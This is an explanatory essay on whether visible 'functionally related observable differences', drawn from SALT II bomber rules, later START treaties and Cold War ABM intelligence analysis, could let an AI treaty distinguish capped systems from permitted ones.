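# Functionally related observable differences: can visible features separate limited AI systems from permitted ones?

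## Why a treaty needs to tell limited systems from permitted ones

Functionally related observable differences (FRODs) are visible features that show whether a weapon can carry out a mission that a treaty limits. The term comes from SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Its negotiators needed the term because some aircraft built like heavy bombers did other work. The ABM Treaty of 1972 had a related problem. It restricted defences against ballistic missiles but not air-defence missiles, and each side could fear that the other would upgrade the latter into missile defences. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would probably face both problems. A state that agreed to give up some AI systems would want to keep very similar ones, and its rivals would want a way to check which ones it had built.

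A *capped* system is one that a treaty forbids or limits in number or ability. A *permitted* system resembles a capped one, but the treaty does not restrict it. A *marker* is any feature proposed as a way to tell the two apart.

A treaty needs visible markers because states rarely want to give up a whole family of machines. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit is similar to one that carries a warhead to another continent. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), available from the American Presidency Project, exempted launchers for space vehicles from its ceilings and forbade either side to convert them into launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). An exemption like this works only to the extent that each side can see whether the other's launchers qualify.

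### A violation missed, or an innocent system accused

A state that cannot see the difference may take a capped system for a permitted one. Nuclear inspection offers a documented case. Most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons but may keep nuclear material for energy, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do not divert it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well this has worked. The agency's older system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections, which drove governments to strengthen the system a good deal. (In every case that Baker counts, outsiders discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon.)

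Baker also argues that weak verification does damage before anyone has cheated. A state tempted to cheat has less to fear, and an honest state has more reason to break the rules itself, in case its rival is already doing so. If a state does cheat, the others are less likely to stop it. The argument assumes that states can tell when verification is weak, which seems fair for treaties that experts study this closely.

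The opposite mistake is to take a permitted system for a capped one. SALT II defined a cruise missile, roughly, as an unmanned guided craft that flies on aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon. Apart from the weapon, a reconnaissance drone fits that definition. The two governments therefore agreed that an unarmed, unmanned craft would not count as a cruise missile if externally visible design features distinguished it from one. A state whose drones lacked such features had little protection against the charge that they were missiles.

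A party falsely accused in this way must either open up a machine or site that it had good reasons to keep closed, or refuse and look guilty. Meanwhile, the accuser may stop complying itself. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the American president decided whether to raise a suspicion with Moscow during the SALT years, on the advice of a National Security Council working group. The paper also attributes some of the room for dispute to deliberately ambiguous treaty language. Some related aircraft were hard to classify even in plain view. A history of the talks from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows the two sides disagreeing at length over whether the Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire was a heavy bomber.

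For any given marker, parties that interpret the evidence more suspiciously will catch more violations but also make more false accusations. To reduce both missed violations and false accusations, they need a better marker or more evidence.

### Checking from outside, and counting by type

Each side monitored compliance with SALT II through *national technical means*, meaning its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) explains. Neither sent inspectors into the other country. Article XV barred each government from interfering with the other's sensors or using deliberate concealment that impeded them.

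This works for objects that are large, fixed and slow to build. A satellite can photograph a missile silo repeatedly during its construction. It works less well for signals, because a state can encrypt them. Neither country ratified SALT II, though according to the Center both honoured it until 1986. When President Reagan abandoned it that year, the violations he cited included Soviet encryption of the data missiles sent back during test flights.

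SALT II set a separate, lower ceiling for missiles with several warheads that can each strike a different target (MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), but a photograph of a closed silo does not show which kind of missile is inside. The negotiators therefore adopted a *type rule*, under which all items of a type count as having the limited ability if one of them has it. Once a state had developed and tested a launcher for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted towards the MIRV ceiling, except those it kept for tests and training. The parties also agreed to count every ICBM launcher at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile areas, towards that ceiling.

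The type rule classified a missile by whether any missile of its type had ever flown with several independently aimed warheads. Sensors watching a test range have some chance of detecting such a flight, whereas a satellite cannot detect what is in a silo. If a type had flown both with one warhead and with several, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, so a state used up its MIRV allowance even if it put single warheads on them. In effect, the parties accepted unfairly counting some single-warhead missiles as MIRVed in order to miss fewer violations.

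Markers reduce that unfairness by letting a state remove harmless items from the count. SALT II applied a type rule to cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres, but it exempted shorter-range missiles if their externally visible design features distinguished them from the longer-range ones.

All of this assumes that a "type" is defined by physical features. Missiles of one type share a length, a diameter and a weight, and a state can't change those without building a different missile. But two copies of an AI system can share every visible feature and still do different jobs.

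### What an AI system consists of

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a count or an answer. The output depends on the input and on the model's *weights*, a long list of numbers set by *training*. During training, the developer's computers run examples through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a great many times. *Inference* is running the trained model on new inputs, which usually doesn't change the weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model. It usually takes far less computing than the first training because the model already has much of the ability it needs.

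An agricultural company might train an image model to count crops from the air, using drone photographs in which people have marked each plant. Farmers then run the model on pictures of their own fields to estimate the harvest. Much of what it learns, such as how to pick out edges or separate one object from its neighbour, is also useful for counting other things. An army that obtained the model's weights could fine-tune them on photographs of tanks. The drone, the camera, the computer and the size of the model file could all stay the same. The numbers in the file would change, but nobody could tell by looking through them that the model now counts tanks.

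Developers also add *safeguards*, meaning refusal training, filters and access rules that restrict what users get from a model. Suppose the army's version went on sale to farmers with a filter that blocked any picture of a military vehicle. Farmers would get only crop counts, but the model itself could still count tanks. A foreign government that tested it through a subscription would therefore learn what customers get, which may be much less than what the model can do.

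The crop counter is a *narrow system*, meaning it is competent in one domain or a few related ones. A *general system* is competent across many unrelated domains, including some that its developers did not build it for. The familiar example is the large language models behind chat assistants, which can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test.

### Two separate distinctions

A treaty might try to separate civilian AI systems from military ones, or narrow systems from general ones. The first distinction depends on who uses a system and for what, the second depends on how much the system can do, and every combination is possible. The two are easy to confuse because military systems and very general ones both sound more dangerous.

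| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A weather model; the crop counter | A missile-guidance network; the tank counter |
| **General** | An assistant that answers questions and writes code for the public | A similar model that sifts intelligence and drafts plans for a headquarters |

Retraining a crop-counting system to count tanks makes it military, but it remains narrow. Installing a public assistant at a military headquarters also makes it military, possibly without changing its weights. A treaty that capped general systems would cover both the public and the military assistant but not a missile-guidance network. A treaty that capped military systems would cover the guidance network but not the public assistant, however capable it became. A marker that worked perfectly for one of these treaties could therefore be useless for the other.

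Baker gives two sample rules that show the difference, without endorsing either. The first would halt the training of a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective test. This rule concerns ability and would apply equally to companies and armies. The second would require special training measures to reduce unintended behaviour in large models used in autonomous weapons. Anyone checking compliance would first have to know which models were going into weapons.

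The civilian-military line is also less clear than it looks in the table. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists military uses ranging from intelligence analysis and targeting recommendations to routine back-office work. A model that predicts when an engine will need repair might serve an airline and an air force equally well. The treaty's drafters would have to decide whether the air force's copy is a "military system" before anyone looked for a marker.

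### Why not cap the whole family?

States can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting a broader class that is easier to see. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collected examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles because missiles are easier to observe than the nuclear warheads that worried governments. CNAS suggested that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could similarly prohibit every small armed drone, whether or not it was intelligent. The CNAS survey gives this approach some historical support, since complete bans on a weapon mostly lasted longer than rules that allowed it in some circumstances. The American-Soviet treaties were an exception. Their complicated rules worked for a time, which CNAS attributed to there being only two parties and to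 the rules applying in peacetime.

A broad ban is a real option for a physical weapon with AI inside it, but it looks hopeless for AI as such. CNAS compared a pledge of "no AI" to states deciding on "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. No state will give up AI that forecasts weather and counts crops in order to get rid of AI that counts tanks. A treaty on AI models would therefore have to cap some models and permit similar ones, and it would need markers to tell them apart.

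Software makes functionally related observable differences hard to find. CNAS pointed out that a "smart" bomb, missile or car may look the same as a "dumb" one. The sensors may be visible, but the algorithm that uses them may not be. Even if inspectors got close enough to examine the software, the host could change it after they left, and a state can update software much faster than it can build missiles.

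### No such treaty is in force

As of late November 2026, no AI treaty in force appears to use markers of this kind. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but as War on the Rocks noted, neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, or amounts to arms control. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on human involvement (Udinmwen, *Trump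 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Talks among a wider group of states have not gone further. On 21 November, a United Nations conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to work out an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate* (2026). There is still no binding treaty devoted to such weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

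Even the loose promise to keep a human involved would be hard to check from outside. A missile launch looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a model made the decision, and CNAS thought an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI's role in nuclear command and control.

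## Functionally related observable differences in the bomber treaties

Satellite photographs can show a bomber parked on an airfield but not who decided to launch a missile, so bombers were a fairly promising subject for markers. Even so, the American and Soviet governments argued about them for most of the 1970s.

At first they left bombers alone. Their interim agreement of 1972 (part of SALT I) limited missile launchers and exempted bombers, as another Heritage Foundation paper recounts. The difficulty of drawing a line was already familiar by then. Croker, in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, describes how both sides agreed in 1968 to keep bombers out of the planned talks, in Washington's case partly because it found strategic aircraft hard to separate from tactical ones. (Croker, a US Air Force colonel, wrote his study at a State Department seminar in 1979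 and 1980.)

SALT II put heavy bombers under the same ceiling as missile launchers, 2,400 per side at first and 2,250 from 1981. Each side could choose its own mix, so every aircraft counted as a heavy bomber left room for one fewer missile launcher. When the treaty was signed, the United States declared 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union 156. Each side had reason to leave aircraft such as tankers and patrol planes out of its own total, and to be suspicious when the other side did so.

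### Which aircraft counted

In the treaty text that the American Presidency Project reproduces, Article II(3) identifies heavy bombers in four ways:

- by name, for current types: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev (known in the West as Bear and Bison);
- by ability, for any future type that could carry out the mission of a heavy bomber at least as well as those;
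- by cruise missiles, for any type of bomber equipped for ones that could fly more than 600 kilometres;
- by ballistic missiles, for any type of bomber equipped to launch ones with that range from the air.

Neither side had any air-launched ballistic missiles, but cruise missiles were about to become important. A bomber can release cruise missiles far from the target, so its own range is a poor guide to which targets it can hit. Under the cruise-missile rule, even a small bomber counted as "heavy" if its owner armed it with qualifying cruise missiles.

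"Bomber" meant an aircraft of a type originally built to carry bombs or missiles. That definition alone would have left a gap, since a state could arm a transport plane with cruise missiles. Article VIII therefore forbade the parties to flight-test long-range cruise missiles from other aircraft or to convert such aircraft into heavy bombers. As an exception, each side could equip up to sixteen aircraft for testing such missiles, and these did not count toward the 2,400 ceiling.

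The type rule applied to bombers as it did to missiles, so every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber. This was awkward for a state that had used a bomber's airframe for something else. A tanker built from a Myasishchev bomber, for example, would have counted toward the total even though it carried only fuel.

### What the definition required

The exemption is in the Fourth Agreed Statement, one of the interpretations that the two leaders signed along with the treaty. An aircraft that would otherwise count as a heavy bomber was exempt if it had functionally related observable differences showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. Similar wording exempted aircraft that could not perform the mission of a bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles.

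The First Common Understanding then defined functionally related observable differences as differences in an aircraft's observable features that indicate whether it can perform one of those missions. These differences had to be verifiable by national technical means. To help with verification, the parties could take *cooperative measures*, which are steps that make a state's own compliance easier for others to check.

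To qualify, a difference must be both functionally related and observable. If an air force paints its tankers orange, the paint is observable but does not stop an aircraft from dropping bombs. If it instead removes the wiring that releases the bombs, the aircraft can no longer drop them, but outsiders cannot see the change. To meet both conditions, the air force would have to do something like remove the bomb bay and close up the fuselage. (These examples are illustrative, as the treaty gives none.) Even then, the owner might need to display the change, because a bomb bay is on the underside of an aircraft and satellites look down from above.

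A state also had to show that the aircraft was *unable* to do the mission, not just that it did other work. Unmodified B-52s that a squadron used only for reconnaissance still counted as heavy bombers. The treaty was less strict about missile launchers, since Article VII exempted those used only for testing or training. A launcher at a known test range is perhaps easier to trust than an aircraft that can fly to an operational base overnight.

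Under an understanding attached to Article VI of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the procedures for subtracting converted bombers from a state's total also had to rely on functionally related observable differences. A bomber converted to carry long-range cruise missiles counted toward the total as soon as it left the workshop, without such proof. The asymmetry makes sense because a state has little reason to pretend that it owns more capped aircraft than it does.

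The treaty did not define the "mission of a heavy bomber" by range, payload or any other measurable quantity. It left the criteria for future types to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which the two governments discussed compliance. The lack of a definition did little harm in the case of a tanker version of a known bomber, because everyone knew what the original could do. It was a more serious problem for a new aircraft with borderline abilities.

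### A looser standard for cruise-missile carriers

The negotiators accepted a weaker standard in one situation. A heavy bomber of a current type, such as a B-52, stayed out of the category of cruise-missile carriers if *externally observable differences* distinguished it from the bombers in that category. These are visible features that distinguish two versions but need not affect what either can do. An unmodified B-52 could therefore be capable of carrying long-range cruise missiles, as long as it looked different from the B-52s that carried them.

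The treaty does not explain why it relaxed the rule, but the way it counted bombers suggests a reason. A B-52 without cruise missiles was still a heavy bomber and still counted towards the 2,400. The remaining question was whether it also counted towards a second ceiling of 1,320, which covered cruise-missile carriers together with launchers for MIRVed missiles. A mistake about cruise missiles would therefore affect only the second count, whereas mistaking a bomber for a tanker could leave it out of both. The strict standard would also have been hard to meet honestly. A workshop that can equip one B-52 for cruise missiles can probably equip the next one, and making the others permanently unable to carry them might have damaged useful aircraft.

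In the American fleet, the distinction was needed even within a single model. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Retirement for B-52G* (1983) reported that about ninety B-52Gs were designated as cruise-missile carriers, each nominally with twelve missiles, and that another sixty-one were to be available for conventional missions. Identifying an aircraft as a B-52G was therefore not enough to tell which ceiling it came under.

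The United States gave the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles an extra fairing, a smooth outer covering that shapes airflow over part of an aircraft. Observers who saw the fairing could count the aircraft as a cruise-missile carrier. The fairing neither held nor released the missiles, so a B-52G without one might have carried them just as well after the same internal work. It served as a label, and was harder to miss than paint because it was built into the aircraft's shape.

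The fairing also marked the capped aircraft, whereas a functionally related difference marks the permitted one, so a state would cheat differently under each standard. To disguise a bomber as a tanker under the strict standard, it would have to restore whatever ability the tanker had lost. To hide a cruise-missile carrier under the looser standard, it could equip a bomber with the missiles and leave off the fairing.

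The label is still useful. Once the parties have agreed on a visible difference, a photograph of an unmarked B-52G carrying cruise missiles would be evidence of a violation, and the owner could hardly claim that the observer had misunderstood. Without that agreement, a photograph of a B-52G near some cruise missiles would prove very little. The label also makes an honest state's forces easier to count, but it helps much less in finding a violation that nobody has photographed.

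In November 1986 the United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 by deploying its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported. Because the Pentagon announced the deployment, the episode is not evidence that the fairing would have exposed a secret one.

SALT II also applied the looser standard to missile silos. If either side built new silos or significantly changed existing ones, those for MIRVed missiles had to be distinguishable from the others by externally observable design features. Programmes already under way were exempt, so the rule would have made silos easier to tell apart gradually, without requiring either side to rebuild finished ones.

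### Tankers, patrol aircraft and drones

The thirty-one Myasishchev tankers are the treaty's clearest use of the strict standard. The Soviet Union promised that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it would give them functionally related observable differences indicating that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. Thirty-one is a significant number, equal to a fifth of the heavy bombers that Moscow declared.

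The text specifies the result and lets the Soviet Union decide how to achieve it. Moscow could therefore choose the cheapest suitable modification, but the two sides could later dispute whether it was good enough. Neither country ratified SALT II, so the six months never formally began, and the promise shows only what the negotiators thought a sufficient marker would do, not how well one worked in service.

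The parties took a different approach to the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber. In the Fifth Agreed Statement, they declared that Tupolev-142s "in their current configuration" were a different type from the listed heavy bombers, and that the Fourth Agreed Statement did not apply to them. The Soviet Union did not have to add any feature or show that the aircraft was incapable of bombing.

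Exempting an aircraft by name is quick and avoids a technical dispute about an aircraft that both sides already know. But it depends on the aircraft's configuration staying the same. The statement allowed the Soviet Union to improve the Tupolev-142 for hunting submarines, and some such improvements, like more fuel or a larger weapons bay, could also make it a better bomber. The negotiators evidently saw the danger of repeating the arrangement, because they added that it set no precedent for other aircraft.

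The treaty required unarmed drones to have an external design that distinguished them from cruise missiles. If a state tested or deployed one drone of a type to deliver weapons, all drones of that type counted as weapon carriers. The parties also agreed not to convert unarmed drones into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or to convert such missiles into unarmed drones.

The ban on turning missiles into drones looks odd at first, because it stops a state from disarming a weapon. It does protect the marker, however. If a state flew former cruise missiles as reconnaissance drones, its permitted drones would have the same shape as its capped missiles, and an observer could no longer use the shape to separate them. Both governments also stated that they had no plans to put long-range unarmed drones on aircraft, and undertook to give notice well in advance if that changed. (Target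 drones, which gunners and pilots shoot at for practice, were an exception.)

Neither the marker nor the ban made conversion physically difficult. A drone's visible features might have nothing to do with its ability to carry a warhead, and a ban on conversion works only if the state complies or others notice when it doesn't.

### The Backfire bomber

The Soviet Tupolev-22M, or Backfire, was a harder case because the two sides disagreed about the aircraft itself. American analysts knew of a prototype by 1970. Croker reports that their early estimates put its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles at high altitude, which would have been enough for an intercontinental flight. The first version fell short of the designed range, and the Soviet designers produced an improved one with longer wings.

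The improved Backfire had an estimated combat radius, the distance it could fly out and return without refuelling, of at least 2,500 nautical miles. It weighed more than twice as much as the American FB-111, which Washington did not count as a heavy bomber, and nearly two-thirds as much as the B-1. It could reach anywhere in NATO Europe at low altitude and return. It also had a probe for refuelling in flight.

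Whether the Backfire could perform the mission of a heavy bomber depended on whether one-way flights counted. According to a newspaper report that Croker quotes, it probably could not fly to the United States and back without refuelling, but it might deliver nuclear weapons on a one-way trip. American critics of the negotiations wanted to count it as a heavy bomber. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, initially told journalists that neither the Backfire nor the FB-111 was one. The American delegation nevertheless included the Backfire in its draft treaty text in 1975.

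Better photographs would not have resolved the dispute. The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency disagreed over the evidence, and the chief American negotiator concluded that his side had a weak case. A working group tried to define "heavy bomber", but argued so bitterly that the negotiator told it to stop. Refuelling was an especially awkward subject because American bombers relied on it heavily, and Washington preferred to keep its own tankers out of the talks.

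The Backfire also raised the *upgrade problem*, the risk that a permitted system is improved, quickly or secretly, until it does what a capped one does. The Pentagon judged that the Soviet Union could extend the bomber's range fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks outside the aircraft or in the weapons bay. Better engines or a longer fuselage would take more work. An observer might notice a longer fuselage, but a tank inside a closed weapons bay would be much harder to see.

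The two governments eventually left the Backfire out of the count and relied on Soviet assurances. On 16 June 1979, two days before they signed the treaty, Leonid Brezhnev gave Jimmy Carter a written statement that the aircraft was a medium-range bomber. He said the Soviet Union would not enable it to strike American territory, whether by increasing its radius of action or by refuelling it in flight. He also said the Soviet Union would not raise the production rate, and confirmed that it would not exceed thirty a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

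These promises varied in how easily an outsider could check them. With sensors and intelligence, an outsider had some chance of estimating how many Backfires a factory produced, and perhaps of noticing regular refuelling exercises, but could not observe an intention to leave the aircraft's range alone. The production limit was also generous. At thirty a year, the Soviet Union could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, more than the 156 heavy bombers it declared in 1979.

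Croker thought that the concession would be very difficult to reverse in later talks, and expected governments to deal with the Backfire as a threat to Europe instead. By his account, the aircraft was never one of the major issues in SALT II, but the treaty's opponents made it one of their favourite arguments. A disputed classification can evidently lose a treaty more support than one would expect from the number of weapons involved.

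### Separating nuclear from conventional bombers

These SALT II rules separated heavy bombers from other aircraft, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles from bombers without them. None of the rules separated nuclear bombers from conventional ones. A B-52 counted as a heavy bomber even if it carried only conventional bombs, and the definition of a cruise missile covered missiles that delivered any kind of weapon.

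START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear forces, introduced the distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear bombers. The State Department's *Definitions Annex* sorts heavy bombers into five categories: bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, bombers with other nuclear weapons, bombers equipped for non-nuclear armaments, test bombers and training bombers. The classification mattered because, according to the State Department's *Treaty Articles*, START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and to 6,000 attributed warheads, including those attributed to its deployed heavy bombers.

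START I also broadened the definition of "bomber". SALT II had covered types originally built to carry bombs or missiles and dealt with converted aircraft through a separate ban. Under START I, an aircraft was a bomber if any aircraft of its type had been built or later converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles. If a state converted one transport plane to carry bombs, every plane of that type would count as a bomber under the treaty.

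Rules that rely on an aircraft's structure can become outdated when the structure changes. *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on START I's conversion and elimination rules, notes that the parties had no agreed procedure for eliminating heavy bombers without tail sections. A joint commission would have to agree on one before either side could remove such a bomber from the count by eliminating it. This gap suggests that the existing procedure relied on visibly altering the tail.

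New START, signed in 2010, built the nuclear distinction into its counting rules. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, applied to a heavy bomber equipped for nuclear armaments as soon as its airframe left the factory. An existing bomber converted to carry nuclear weapons became subject to the treaty when it left the workshop, much as a new cruise-missile carrier had under SALT II. Removing a bomber from the treaty's limits took more steps, because the state had to follow the protocol's rules on conversion, elimination and notification. The protocol also covered inspections, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

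According to Inside Defense, each deployed nuclear-capable bomber counted as one warhead towards New START's limit of 1,550, and each heavy bomber had its own identification number. Individual numbers allow a treaty to treat two aircraft of the same model differently. An inspector can check the number against a list and then examine that aircraft, which SALT II's observers could not do from orbit. This is somewhat less convenient than a type rule, because knowing that one bomber has been converted does not establish the status of the others.

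The United States converted its B-1B bombers to conventional weapons during the New START period. Much of what makes an aircraft nuclear-capable is too small for a satellite to see. For example, mechanics might block the points where nuclear missiles attach to a bomber and remove the cables that carry the arming signal. Both changes directly affect the bomber's ability to deliver nuclear weapons, but an inspector has to stand beside the aircraft to confirm them, and also has to judge how long they would take to undo.

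Russia later objected that it could not confirm that some American conversions of B-52H bombers and submarine missile launchers had left them unable to use nuclear weapons. This kind of conversion naturally led to disagreement, because a government can show an inspector that a part is missing more easily than it can show that it has no means of putting the part back. New START expired in February 2026. Converted bombers still have whatever physical changes their owners made, but the treaty no longer requires Russia or the United States to report conversions or admit the other's inspectors.

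The same treaty, New START, avoided the nuclear-conventional distinction where it would have been hardest to check. Miasnikov (2023) explains in *Strategic conventional arms deadlocks and solutions* that the treaty's numerical limits included conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, and that it relied on transparency measures for conventional versions of systems that also existed in nuclear form, including heavy bombers. The parties therefore counted conventional and nuclear warheads on ballistic missiles together, just as SALT II had counted some single-warhead missiles as MIRVed.

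### Sea-launched cruise missiles

Visible markers failed for sea-launched cruise missiles. A nuclear and a conventional version can share a body, an engine and a launcher. An observer cannot reliably determine the range or the type of warhead from the missile's exterior, its test flights or the ship that carries it. The one difference that matters is inside the missile, so an inspector needs some way to examine the contents.

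SALT II's protocol dealt with this by banning both sides from deploying any cruise missile with a range above 600 kilometres on ships, submarines or land-based launchers, whatever its warhead. But the protocol was due to expire at the end of 1981, and a permanent ban would have deprived each navy of a useful conventional weapon. The two governments later handled nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles through declarations, in which each told the other its plans.

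A declaration is better than silence because a state that lies in one risks consequences if the truth comes out. But it is not a marker, because the other side cannot check it against anything visible on the ship. A navy could replace conventional missiles with nuclear ones in the same launchers, and nothing visible would show that the declaration was now false.

### A test of four questions

The bomber treaties do not set out a general test for a good marker. The four questions below are an interpretation of what the treaties' rules were meant to achieve, and no government has adopted them as a standard.

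1. **Can the other side see the feature?** SALT II required verification by national technical means. Later treaties added inspectors, who can see more.
2. **Does the limited ability depend on it?** If not, the feature is only a label.
3. **Is it slow and conspicuous to reverse?** The SALT II definition does not mention this, but its bans on conversion show that the negotiators worried about it.
4. **Does it hold for the whole type?** If it does, a few observations can settle the status of many items. Otherwise someone has to check each one.

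The scores below are judgements based on the treaty texts and the history above. "Unclear" means the answer depends on engineering details that the treaty left open.

| Case | Visible? | Ability depends on it? | Slow and conspicuous to reverse? | Whole type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myasishchev tankers, as promised | Yes, by requirement | Yes, by requirement | Unclear | Yes, all 31 tankers |
| Fairing on cruise-missile B-52Gs | Yes | No | No; the owner can leave it off | Only if the owner marks every carrier |
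| Tupolev-142 | No marker required | No marker required | Unclear | Yes, by name |
| Unarmed drones | Yes, by requirement | Not necessarily | Unclear; conversion banned | Yes |
| Backfire's limited range | Partly | Yes | No; extra tanks are quick to add | Yes, until an upgrade |
| Bombers converted under New START | Mostly to inspectors | Yes, if done properly | Disputed | No, each aircraft separately |
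| Nuclear and conventional sea-launched cruise missiles | No | No visible feature to assess | No visible feature to assess | No |

The tankers score highest, but their score is based on what the treaty requires, since its text doesn't describe a specific modification to inspect. Even for tankers, it is uncertain how hard the change would be to reverse. A tanker with a panel riveted over its bomb bay might look the same from above as one rebuilt without a bomb bay, but it could be turned back into a bomber much sooner.

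Some arrangements were useful despite a poor score. The B-52G fairing fails on function and reversal, but the aircraft it distinguished were all heavy bombers, so a mistake had limited consequences. The parties accepted the Tupolev-142 without a required marker because they were dealing with one familiar aircraft. Neither arrangement would be safe for a large or unfamiliar class of systems in which a single mistake would have serious consequences.

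The questions also assume that the parties agree on which ability they are limiting, but they disagreed about this for the Backfire. Range clearly affects whether a bomber can reach another continent, and both governments could estimate it. But they could not determine from any visible feature whether a bomber that might not return from such a flight should count as a heavy bomber.

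## The ABM Treaty and the fear of upgraded air-defence missiles

Before the Backfire dispute, American intelligence agencies spent years disagreeing about whether a Soviet air-defence missile could stop nuclear warheads. Everyone agreed that a missile able to do so would be a missile defence. In the Backfire dispute, by contrast, both governments knew roughly what the aircraft could do but disagreed about what to call it. The last formal objections in the missile dispute disappeared in 1971. A year later, the negotiators of the ABM Treaty had to write a rule for missiles of the same kind.

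An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. An air-defence system also uses radars, interceptors and launchers, but against aircraft. The main difference is the speed of the target. An aircraft flying at three times the speed of sound covers less than one kilometre per second, whereas a strategic ballistic missile, which carries nuclear warheads between continents, reaches about seven.

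Each superpower relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one could defend its whole territory against missiles, the other would probably build more missiles to get through. An air-defence network that was secretly a missile defence would therefore have mattered a great deal.

### A launch site near Tallinn

On 18 July 1964, an American reconnaissance satellite dropped a capsule of film that showed two launch sites of an unfamiliar pattern. According to Manteuffel's *An enigma behind the curtain*, one was near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and the other near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. The Tallinn site had room for five batteries of six launchers each. Neither site had missiles or radars yet, so the analysts gave them a label that covered both air defence and missile defence.

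They had some reason to suspect missile defence. The Soviet Union had a test centre for it at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, and in November 1964 it paraded a missile through Moscow that the announcer said could intercept ballistic missiles at great distances. The missile, which the Americans called Galosh, was an ABM interceptor, but it belonged to a separate system around Moscow. When CIA analysts compared it with the buildings at Tallinn in April 1965, it looked too large to fit the buildings, and another known missile looked too small.

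The right missile stayed out of sight until February 1966. During development, the Soviet Union could keep missiles indoors and schedule tests for when no satellite was overhead. A missile on duty has to stand on its launcher for days, so a satellite will eventually photograph it.

### Arguing from function to feature

The analysts had no missile to examine, so they asked what a missile defence would need and looked for those things in the photographs. By August 1967, the CIA had four such arguments, all pointing to air defence.

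A missile can steer with wings only where there is air to push against, so a winged missile is a poor choice for hitting warheads in space. The first report of the missile, in 1966, seemed to support the opposite conclusion. It described a cluster of three boosters and no wings, which suggested great speed and little need to manoeuvre in the atmosphere. In 1967 the CIA re-examined the evidence and concluded that it had been seeing the same winged missile from different angles, and that a shadow had confused the earlier analysts.

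The radars at the Tallinn-type sites turned mechanically and closely resembled those of older air-defence systems. The CIA thought missile defence needed electronically steered radars, which can move a beam without moving the antenna. The Soviet Union was building large radars of this kind near Moscow, but many of the Tallinn-type sites were outside their coverage.

Most analysts believed the missile would need a nuclear warhead because it was not accurate enough to destroy an incoming warhead with conventional explosives. Nobody had seen facilities for storing or handling nuclear weapons at any of the sites.

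**Location.** The sites formed a long barrier, like those of the SA-2, the main Soviet anti-aircraft missile. This layout would have left large gaps if the new missile could defend only the area immediately around it.

None of these arguments is conclusive alone. A winged missile might still catch a warhead in its last seconds, after it has fallen back into the atmosphere. Storage buildings can be added later or might not look as expected. But the arguments are stronger together, because the system might have intercepted warheads either in space, far from the launcher, or low down and close to it. The wings counted against interception in space and the wide spacing of the sites counted against close defence, so an analyst who still believed in a missile defence had to explain away at least one of these features.

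The wings come closest to what SALT II would later call a functionally related observable difference, because they were visible and the missile's ability to steer in air depended on them. But SALT II's definition was about what a system could not do, and the wings showed this less clearly than they showed what the missile was designed to do.

### Dissent in the intelligence estimates

The CIA's director was responsible for the main text of each National Intelligence Estimate, which summarised the views of all the American intelligence agencies. An agency head who disagreed could add a footnote. None did so on Tallinn in December 1964, when the evidence was so thin that the estimate called any judgement premature.

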